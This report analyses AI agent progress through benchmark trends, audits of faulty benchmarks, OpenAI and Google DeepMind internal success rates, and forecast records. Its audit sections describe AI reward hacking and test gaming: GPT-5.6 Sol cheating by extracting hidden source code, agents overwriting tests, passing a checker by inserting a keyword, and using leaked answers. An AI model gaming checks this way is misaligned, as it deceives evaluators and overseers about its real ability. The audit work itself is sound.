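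None of these fitted lines can continue for long. Claude Opus 4.8 already passes 85.7% of the checks on finished work and 87.9% of the checks on procedure. At the fitted rates, scores would rise from there to 100% in about 11 months for finished work and six months for procedure. Eight models are too few to show where a line would start to bend. The slopes also aren't a clean measure of progress over time, because the models differ in size as well as age, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8.

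The size of the gain also depends on the scoring rule. Under "strict" scoring, which requires the finished work to pass every check, Haiku 4.5 scored 12.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 40.9%, more than three times as high. Their loose scores were 70.0% and 85.7%, a gain of about a fifth. A sample of 100 tasks had 771 checks, or nearly eight per task. If checks passed or failed independently, the strict scores would be about 6% and 30%. The real scores are higher, so failed checks probably cluster in certain tasks, as on OSWorld 2.0.

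Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no scale of AI ability has equal units in the way that temperature does, so a curve's shape partly reflects the scale. The same models' progress can be exponential in task length, linear on the Epoch index and S-shaped on a benchmark.

METR's formula shows how. The odds of success on a task are (h / t)^β, so each time the horizon h doubles, the odds on every task grow by the same factor, 2^β, and the success rate follows an S-curve. Suppose that β is 1, the horizon starts at eight minutes and it doubles every four months, which makes it eight times as long each year. Three imaginary benchmarks, each with tasks of one length, would then have these scores:

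| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 8 min | 1 h 4 min | 8 h 32 min | 68 h |
| 8-minute tasks | 50% | 89% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 64-minute tasks | 11% | 50% | 89% | 98% |
| 512-minute tasks | 2% | 11% | 50% | 89% |

Each benchmark follows the same S-curve as the benchmark with shorter tasks, one year later. The horizon's growth never slows, even though progress on any one benchmark seems to stall near the top. With a lower β, the curves rise more gradually.

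OSWorld roughly fits this account. Going from 12% to the human score of 72% multiplies the odds of success by 19. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, this rise should take 18 months with a β of 1, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 30 months with a β of 0.6, close to the value for Opus 4.5. Agents actually took 20 to 24 months.

ARC-AGI-3 scores don't fit the trend at all. In the standard setup, they rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in less than two months, when a similar growth in the odds of success should have taken a year and a half. The benchmark's squared scoring formula exaggerates improvement, but probably not enough to explain the difference. A time horizon measured on software tasks is a fair guide to how quickly scores rise on similar work, but a much poorer guide to when agents will master unfamiliar kinds of work.

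## Benchmark audits: faulty tasks, cheating and changed conditions

Fitted trends take published scores at face value, but audits have found that some popular benchmarks reject correct work, or accept wrong work, on a large share of their tasks. Suppose a benchmark fails every agent on a share a of its tasks and passes every agent on a share b. An agent that can really do a share s of such tasks then scores

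- measured score = b + (1 − a − b) × s

If a benchmark marks 20% of correct solutions as wrong and 10% of incorrect solutions as correct, an agent whose true success rate rises from 30% to 80% seems to improve only from 31% to 66%. Both kinds of error make progress look slower when their rates stay the same. Progress can look faster than it is when someone repairs faulty tasks between two tests, or when newer agents exploit loopholes that older ones missed.

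### Answer keys that reject correct work

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed every task in τ-bench and estimated that errors in the tasks limited agents to success rates of about 70% on the airline half and 92% on the retail half. In one airline task, the customer's flight is late, but the customer doesn't want to change or cancel it. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key requires the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails the task.

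Many instructions also left out details that the grading depended on. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues found gaps like this in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail ones. They corrected the errors, filled in the instructions and tested three models on both versions:

| | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
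|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 came last on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. Some of the increase in scores may come from the fuller instructions, which could also have made tasks that had no faults easier.

Rabanser and colleagues avoided that problem by dropping the 24 airline tasks with errors instead of rewriting them. The top success rate is 58.8% on Princeton's list for all 50 tasks and 83.1% on its list for the 26 clean tasks. Each list has 13 agents, and the gap between the weakest and strongest is 37.5 points with the faulty tasks and 51 without them, so the errors narrowed the gap by about a quarter. They also distorted calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer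 key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve on the clean tasks.

Anyone comparing scores across years also needs to check the benchmark version, because the maintainers added corrected tasks in τ³-bench, the March 2026 successor to Yao and colleagues' original τ-bench.

### Strict tests and leaked answers on SWE-bench

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the flawed tests required something that the description didn't mention. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working fix fails if it uses another name. In another, the tests cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

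If the tests for those 82 problems rejected every solution based on the description alone, a model that hadn't memorized the missing details couldn't score above 83.6%. The top score was 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit, but developers have since reported about 95%. A model at 95% fails 25 problems, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82. Some of the flaws may be less serious than the engineers thought, and models may guess some of the missing details, but they have also memorized some.

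OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 was using knowledge from outside the task descriptions when the model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Such knowledge added at most about 6.2 percentage points to the score through these 31 problems, but it may also have helped on ordinary ones.

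OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced parts of the reference solutions or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the answers, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome because a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the top score, but its published examples are specific enough for others to check.

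Leaked answers make scores rise faster from one model generation to the next, because newer models are more likely to have trained on them. On SWE-bench Verified, strict tests lowered scores at first, and leaked details then helped later models pass those tests.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. Both examined only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so they could have missed broken tasks among the rest.

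Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was weak tests, which could pass an incomplete fix. The other faults mostly cause correct work to fail. Even if every model passed every task with weak tests, the remaining broken tasks would limit a model that doesn't cheat to about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so models can evidently pass some tasks that the engineers called broken.

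Agents can also find answers during a test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, searched the logs of agents on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, and identified eight cases in which an agent had found the official answer online. They also found that a scaffold in τ-bench's official code included real benchmark tasks among the examples it showed the model, so they discarded that scaffold's results.

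Tailoring an agent's training or design to a benchmark is harder to detect because it doesn't require copying answers. It can still have a very large effect, as with the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold that helped enormously on one game and not at all on another. Training a model on close imitations of a benchmark's tasks could produce the same pattern, which only tasks of a different design would reveal.

### Checkers that accept wrong work

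Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in how they judged results, and seven had faults in the tasks or the test environment. The researchers measured the effect of several of these faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline half | passes an agent that does nothing on 38% of tasks | up to 38 points too high |
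| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | never varies the shape or memory layout of the test data | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | ignores irrelevant text in answers and accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | lets agents replace the test files | up to 100% without solving a task |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | relies on websites that have since changed | 28 points too low |

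The τ-bench fault comes from requests that the airline has to refuse, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket. The checker tests whether the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns nothing passes these tasks. Such an agent would score about 38% overall, more than the 35% scored by the GPT-4o agent that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison. If Cuadron and colleagues are right about the 70% limit, a perfect agent could score only about 32 points more than one that did nothing.

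Some of these figures show only that an agent could cheat. The perfect score on SWE-Lancer, for example, demonstrates that an agent could overwrite the tests with one that always passes. The KernelBench figure, by contrast, comes from rechecking code that an AI system wrote, so it is better evidence that a lenient checker inflated a published result.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for people who build benchmarks. It includes keeping agents away from the answers, confirming that a known correct solution passes, and investigating when agents fail easy tasks or pass only hard ones. The team applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, and found that its checker detected one type of attack by looking for the word SLEEP in a database log. An agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in its request, even if the attack failed. This flaw alone had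 inflated results by 32.5 points.

### Cheating and the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR has to decide what to do with runs in which a model exploits such loopholes. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs:

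| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | — |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at METR's earlier rate of one doubling every 131 days.

Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have completed those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model this capable. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. The long tasks have so much influence partly because there are so few of them. The Decoder notes that only five of the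 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

METR's usual rule lowers the measured time horizon of a model that cheats often, while cheating that METR misses raises it. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. The size of the distortion can therefore change from one model to the next, which makes it harder to correct than a fixed number of faulty tasks.

### Tasks that change between tests

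Epoch AI's OSWorld review found that the maintainers had changed about 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 overhaul, on top of the many they changed then. When repairs make impossible tasks possible, scores rise even if agents haven't improved.

Changes to live websites can instead lower scores. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live sites. One task asks for the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and its script looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had already broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks. This explains the 28-point error in the table, but those tasks are only 3.5% of the whole benchmark.

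Epoch AI also judged that about 15% of OSWorld tasks don't require a graphical interface, because agents can do them by typing commands in a terminal. In another 30%, agents can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. Some agents did this even without a code tool. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, installed two Python packages to put contact details into a spreadsheet. These shortcuts are legitimate, but a higher OSWorld score may therefore come from better programming as well as better use of the graphical interface.

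Running the same agents on the old and new versions of a benchmark shows how much the repairs matter. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, did this for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Its makers had reviewed it carefully before release, but 28 tasks needed repair. In 12 of them, a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since release.

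The repairs changed the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points. Most of the change came from five tasks on which success rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%, because the checkers had been rejecting valid solutions. No agent moved more than three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the repaired version, probably because they rarely solve hard tasks and some repairs made the checks stricter. An old leaderboard can therefore rank agents well but misstate how much they have improved.

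### Holding the scaffold fixed and recording the cost

Even when the tasks stay the same, a new model is often tested with a new scaffold. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard separates the scaffold from the benchmark, so testers can change the model while keeping the scaffold and tasks the same. It works with any scaffold that takes in a task and returns an answer in a standard form. The software logs every model call, counts tokens and calculates the cost. It also spreads runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts testing time from weeks to hours.

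Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Before then, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

Agents with similar success rates can differ widely in cost. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in one scaffold and GPT-5 cost $171 in another, though their success rates were two percentage points apart. Spending more didn't reliably improve results either, since raising a model's reasoning effort left its success rate the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. Dollar figures go out of date quickly (the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release), so token counts are more useful for comparisons over time.

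No single scaffold suits all models equally. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better with the SeeAct scaffold. The Mac tasks and the two ARC-AGI-3 setups showed similar differences. A fixed scaffold works best for comparing successive models from one developer, but it can still understate the ability of a new model that works differently from the old one.

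The time limit can affect scores as much as the scaffold does. On the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. When Buchanan and colleagues multiplied the time limit by 32, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. More than half of the failed runs under the normal limit had run out of time. A new model that works faster could therefore score much higher even if it can't solve any tasks that the older model couldn't solve with more time.

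### Checking one claimed jump

Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, report one of the largest rises on any agentic benchmark. WorkBench has 690 office tasks, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings, in a simulated workplace. The best success rate rose from 43% for GPT-4 in March 2024 to 97.7% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Five checks help to show how much of that rise came from better models:

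| Check | Same in both tests? | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | no | Styles and Miller changed the wording or answers of 56 tasks |
| Scaffold | no | the old one picked commands out of the model's text, while the new one uses structured tool calls |
| Attempts | apparently | one result per task |
| Budget | roughly | up to 20 steps, at about 30 cents a task for GPT-4 and 36 for Fable 5 |
| Scoring | no | the checker now accepts more correct answers, which brings the number of affected tasks to about 90 to 95 |

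Styles and Miller retested GPT-4 on both versions of the benchmark to measure the effect of the new tasks and scoring. It scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one, so the corrections raised its score by eight points. GPT-4 had originally scored 43% on the old version, and the six-point increase on retesting may come from the change of scaffold or from chance.

The fairest starting point is therefore 57%, which reduces the rise from 55 points to 41 and the increase in the odds of success from 56-fold to about 32-fold. Chance can't explain a 41-point rise. The 690 tasks come from 69 templates, but even if each template counted as one task, the standard error of GPT-4's score would be only about six points.

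Checking that models had the same step limit doesn't ensure that they used the same reasoning effort. In the same 2026 tests, GPT-5.1 scored 60% and the older GPT-5 scored 84.3%, which suggests that the two models may have run with different default settings.

Leaked answers are a bigger concern. WorkBench's tasks and answers have been on GitHub since 2024, and Styles and Miller kept no hidden set of tasks, so they treat the 41-point rise as an upper bound on real progress. Testing GPT-4 and Fable 5 on unpublished tasks from the same simulated office would show how much of the rise remains.

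## Records of real work: success outside benchmarks

Tasks that people give agents at work have no published answer key, so leaked answers can't inflate the success rate as they may have on WorkBench. These tasks also include the vague requests and unfinished projects that benchmark designers usually leave out. In 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published agents' success rates on tasks from their own employees. These rates are much lower than one would expect from benchmark results, but OpenAI's rose quickly.

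### How OpenAI measures success

The OpenAI report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the coding agents that the company's research organization uses every day. OpenAI counts everyone in that organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

An AI agent, rather than a script, classifies each task's outcome based on the evidence it finds. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome remains uncertain and groups the rest by an estimate of how long each would have taken a person. Its chart of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

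Leaving out uncertain outcomes could greatly distort the success rate. Suppose the classifier marks a fifth of the tasks as uncertain, and agents succeeded on 46% of the others. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 37%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded.

OpenAI's classifier may also be too lenient, as the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index was. The classifier's task is easier than the judge's, because it sometimes has information about what happened after the agent finished. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work at OpenAI that looks complete can still contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to fix.

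### The rise from March to October

A November update with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Rise in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, but they still failed or needed help on most tasks of either length.

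These figures would be considerably higher if they included tasks where agents had help. In the September report, researchers had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so any estimate combining them is rough. But if the same proportion applied in March, agents with some help would have succeeded on more than 26% of the longer tasks, compared with 13% without help.

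This difference also helps make sense of OpenAI's claim in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition and still fail most day-long tasks when it works alone.

### Success by type of work

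Agents were far better at some jobs than others. The highest and lowest rates below cover August 1 to October 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The figures for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Type of task | Success without help |
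|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

Among broader categories, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The time a person takes may be a poor guide to difficulty for some of these jobs. Watching a training run, for example, can take hours without being hard.

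Because success rates differ so much between types of task, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve, as long as researchers give them more of the work they already do well. OpenAI warns about this, and its September report shows some sign of it. Agent use had grown in every category since January, but especially in technical help and monitoring, the two types of task with the highest success rates.

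This shift is unlikely to explain most of the rise, though. Even if researchers had swapped the type of task with the lowest success rate in the table for the type with the highest, they would have had to swap 43% of all their tasks to raise the average by 23 points. Researchers also gave agents more complex work as the agents improved, which would have lowered the success rate.

Some of OpenAI's other records don't depend on an AI judge. Researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions have moved to. One team has also stopped holding office hours for people struggling with experiments. Both changes are consistent with the 72% success rate on technical questions.

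The agents also did much more work. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. EconoTimes reports that researchers had moved to more expensive models and that the scaffolds had changed. As with many benchmark records, the rise in success therefore reflects larger budgets and better scaffolds as well as better models.

Researchers value these agents highly despite the failures. OpenAI asked 101 researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of the agents' exact value. But an agent that fails most long tasks can still be useful to someone who checks its work and steps in.

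### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly sped up the company's AI research as a whole, and that people remain involved even in the parts that AI has begun to automate. When it released Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind also published a chart of success by task length, much like OpenAI's. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show how fast agents were improving.

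*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) cites company figures showing that the share of code changes engineers delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. This share isn't a success rate, because it also depends on how willing engineers are to let an agent work alone.

AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still need edits by a person. On an internal test, Argon solved only about half of the tasks.

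### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam converts both companies' charts into time horizons. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

Naam compares these horizons with what benchmarks would predict. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Extending that relationship to the newest models gives horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as Naam's figures.

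A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 points on the index. At the usual 14 points a year, agents' performance on OpenAI's real work would be almost two years behind their performance on benchmarks.

The size of the gap depends partly on the extrapolation, but there is a gap even without it. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is an older model, and that is still 15 times as long as 16 minutes.

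OpenAI's published rates provide a rough check on the 16-minute figure. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and how steeply success falls with task length, and the two groups of tasks provide just enough data to estimate both. If 2.8 hours represents task length in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, the October rates give a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

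The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck. The calculation does not adjust for impossible requests, and it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Rounding in the published percentages alone could move the result to 13 or 21 minutes. Still, an 80% horizon well under an hour is consistent with the success rates that OpenAI reports.

### Why the gap could be so large

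Part of the gap comes from whose working times the horizon is based on. METR's times come mostly from people new to a project, who took five to eighteen times as long as the project's own staff when METR compared them. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, OpenAI might count a task as 10 to 36 minutes when METR would count it as three hours.

Naam accepts that familiarity could account for as much as a tenfold difference, but argues that the gaps are much larger. METR's range, however, is five- to eighteenfold. Dividing the 33-fold gap by that range leaves roughly a two- to sevenfold difference for other causes to explain.

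If OpenAI's time estimates are consistently too low, the horizons will be too short by the same factor. Random errors in the estimates flatten the curve, as they can on METR's tasks, and so lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% one.

Ambiguous requests have a similar effect. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change during a project, and people can disagree about whether the result is good. If a fifth of requests can't be completed without asking a question, even a perfect agent would succeed without help only 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be almost useless as a measure of its ability.

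The same calculation from OpenAI's rates shows how sensitive the 80% horizon is to such requests. The table assumes that a fixed share of tasks defeats every agent and gives the horizon on the remaining tasks:

| Share of tasks that no agent could finish without help | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |
| 10% | 15 min | 26 min | 1.7-fold |
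| 20% | 19 min | 44 min | 2.3-fold |

Naam's adjustment for ambiguity is therefore one of the most important numbers in the argument. It appears only on the OpenAI side of the comparison, which may be one reason Google's horizon looks shorter.

Given these explanations, a benchmark horizon of nine hours and a workplace horizon of 16 minutes can both be accurate for the same agent. The low success rates on real work are still real, because an employer whose staff know the code and sometimes write vague requests needs agents that can work under those conditions.

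### Code that passes the tests

People at work also judge results by stricter standards than a benchmark's script. Parker Whitfill and colleagues measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified in a METR study, described in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

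The reviewers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. But reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also showed them the original human solutions, which the projects had already adopted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR scaled its results to that figure, so a model with a 68% approval rate would count as equal to the human programmers. After this correction, the models' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores on average.

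The comparison probably still favors people somewhat. The human solutions were the finished versions that the projects had accepted, while the models had no chance to revise their benchmark output after a reviewer's comments. The comparison also included only four reviewers and three projects, so the gap could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

Reviewers rejected changes for breaking other code as well as for style, and a meaningful share failed to fix the problem even though they had passed the tests. The mix of faults changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found more basic functional errors in its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, which automatic tests mostly don't measure.

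METR converted both kinds of score into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the test scores and about eight minutes based on the maintainers' scores. On METR's trend of one doubling every 131 days, agents would need almost a year to make up that difference.

A sixfold difference in standards and a five- to eighteenfold difference in familiarity would together make a difference of 30 to about 110 times, enough to cover the whole gap that Naam found. The comparison is rough because both measurements involve older models, METR made the sixfold estimate at a 50% success rate, and the two effects may overlap. But Naam's gap is about as large as earlier evidence would suggest.

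### Levels and rates of improvement

A low success rate on real work doesn't imply slow improvement. If the time horizons on benchmarks and real work grew equally fast, a 33-fold gap between them would mean a fixed delay of about a year and a half at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

Naam argues that the delay is growing. At an 80% success rate, the horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If no requests were impossible, the calculation from OpenAI's published rates also shows slow growth. The 80% horizon would have risen only 1.3-fold in the seven months from March, from 13 to 16 minutes. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have become almost four times as long.

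The same rates give a very different result for the 50% horizon, which rose 2.6-fold, from 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, though rounding in the percentages could make that anywhere from four to six. This estimate is also more trustworthy, because October's 50% horizon lies within the range of task lengths that OpenAI measured and March's is not far outside it.

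The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. METR found that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. That is 18 times OpenAI's October figure of 2 hours 13 minutes, so familiarity with the code could explain nearly all of the gap at a 50% success rate, but only at the top of METR's range.

One explanation for the slow growth of the 80% horizon is that agents have become better at long tasks but still make occasional mistakes on short ones. The same pattern appeared on METR's own tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon but not for the 80% horizon. A fixed share of impossible requests would also slow the growth, because those requests make up more of the remaining failures as agents improve. If 20% of requests were impossible, the 80% horizon on the others would have risen 2.3-fold, nearly as much as the 50% horizon.

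The maintainers' reviews give some evidence that real-work success rises more slowly than benchmark scores. Approval rates rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic test scores. METR considers this result statistically weaker than the 24-point gap between approval rates and test scores, which is understandable with only five models.

Success can also rise very quickly from a low level. The best score on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, but its projects come with complete briefs and need no knowledge of a company's own systems. The employee tasks in OpenAI's records do involve such knowledge, and the odds of unaided success on them still roughly tripled in seven months.

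## Forecasts compared with results

A curve that fits past scores well is weak evidence that future scores are predictable, because whoever fitted it had already seen the results and could choose the curve's shape, its starting date and which models to include. Choices like these gave doubling times between 89 and 207 days for METR's time horizons. Someone who publishes a forecast can't adjust these choices after seeing the results, so the forecast can prove clearly wrong.

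Forecasts made in advance can also mislead. With hundreds of forecasters, a few will be right by luck, so the median forecast is a fairer test than the most accurate one. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so four good forecasts for the same year are weaker evidence than four independent successes. A good forecast should also be more accurate than a prediction of no change.

### The record so far

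In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that included some benchmark scores. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares several of the scenario's numbers with the results, and *Checking in on AI-2027* quotes the scenario's OSWorld forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts for the end of 2025 from an AI Digest survey of 421 people. The forecasts for the end of 2026 come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

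| Made | Forecaster | Measure and target date | Starting point | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Apr 2025 | *AI 2027* | OSWorld, mid-2025 | 38% | 65% | over 50% |
| start of 2025 | survey median | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| start of 2025 | survey median | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
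| start of 2025 | survey median | Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| start of 2025 | survey median | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| from Aug 2025 | most forecasters | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | — | 3 hours | passed in April 2026 |
| Jan 2026 | Cotra | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | about 5 hours | 24 hours | about a working week by November |
| Mar 2026 | Cotra | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | about 12 hours | over 100 hours | about a working week by November |

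Cybench consists of problems from professional hacking competitions. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert baseline scores 1. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, so a stronger model might have scored higher.

The survey's forecasts for OSWorld and Cybench were too low, but much closer than a forecast of no change would have been. On OSWorld, the median forecast was 12.6 points below the final score, while a forecast of no change would have been 48 points below. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey was only slightly better than a forecast of no change, off by 7.1 points rather than 9.2. *AI 2027* did worse on that benchmark than a forecast of no change would have, because it predicted a rise of 13 points by mid-2025 and the score rose by 2.5.

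The survey's error on OSWorld also depends on which run counts as the result. The survey forecast a score of 60%. Epoch AI first used 66.3% as the result and later changed it to 72.6%, which matches Agent S3's score with ten attempts at each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone with one attempt at each task, had scored 62.9%. The forecast was therefore too low by about 3, 6 or 13 points. The maintainers had also changed most of the tasks in July, so the respondents had forecast scores on a different set of tasks from the one used for the result.

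The same change affects the 65% forecast in *AI 2027*. In XLANG Lab's 2025 retest, o3 scored above 50% in elaborate scaffolds. Sonnet 4.5 was still slightly below 65% in the autumn, so the forecast seems to have been a few months early.

### Why the survey missed

Respondents who explained why they expected little progress on OSWorld often argued that it needs visual skills that language models lack. Epoch AI thinks this argument was overstated, since agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores because strong hacking results would attract scrutiny.

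Respondents pointed out that developers worked especially hard to improve scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some also argued that scores had reached the steep part of an S-curve and would soon level off at around 90%. Scores did not pass 90% until 2026.

The respondents judged their own uncertainty well on the four agentic benchmarks. Some of them gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, depending on the benchmark, with an average of 82%. The OSWorld figure probably uses the earlier result of 66.3%. Only 127 to 149 people gave usable ranges for each benchmark, and they may have been more careful than the rest. For AI companies' revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

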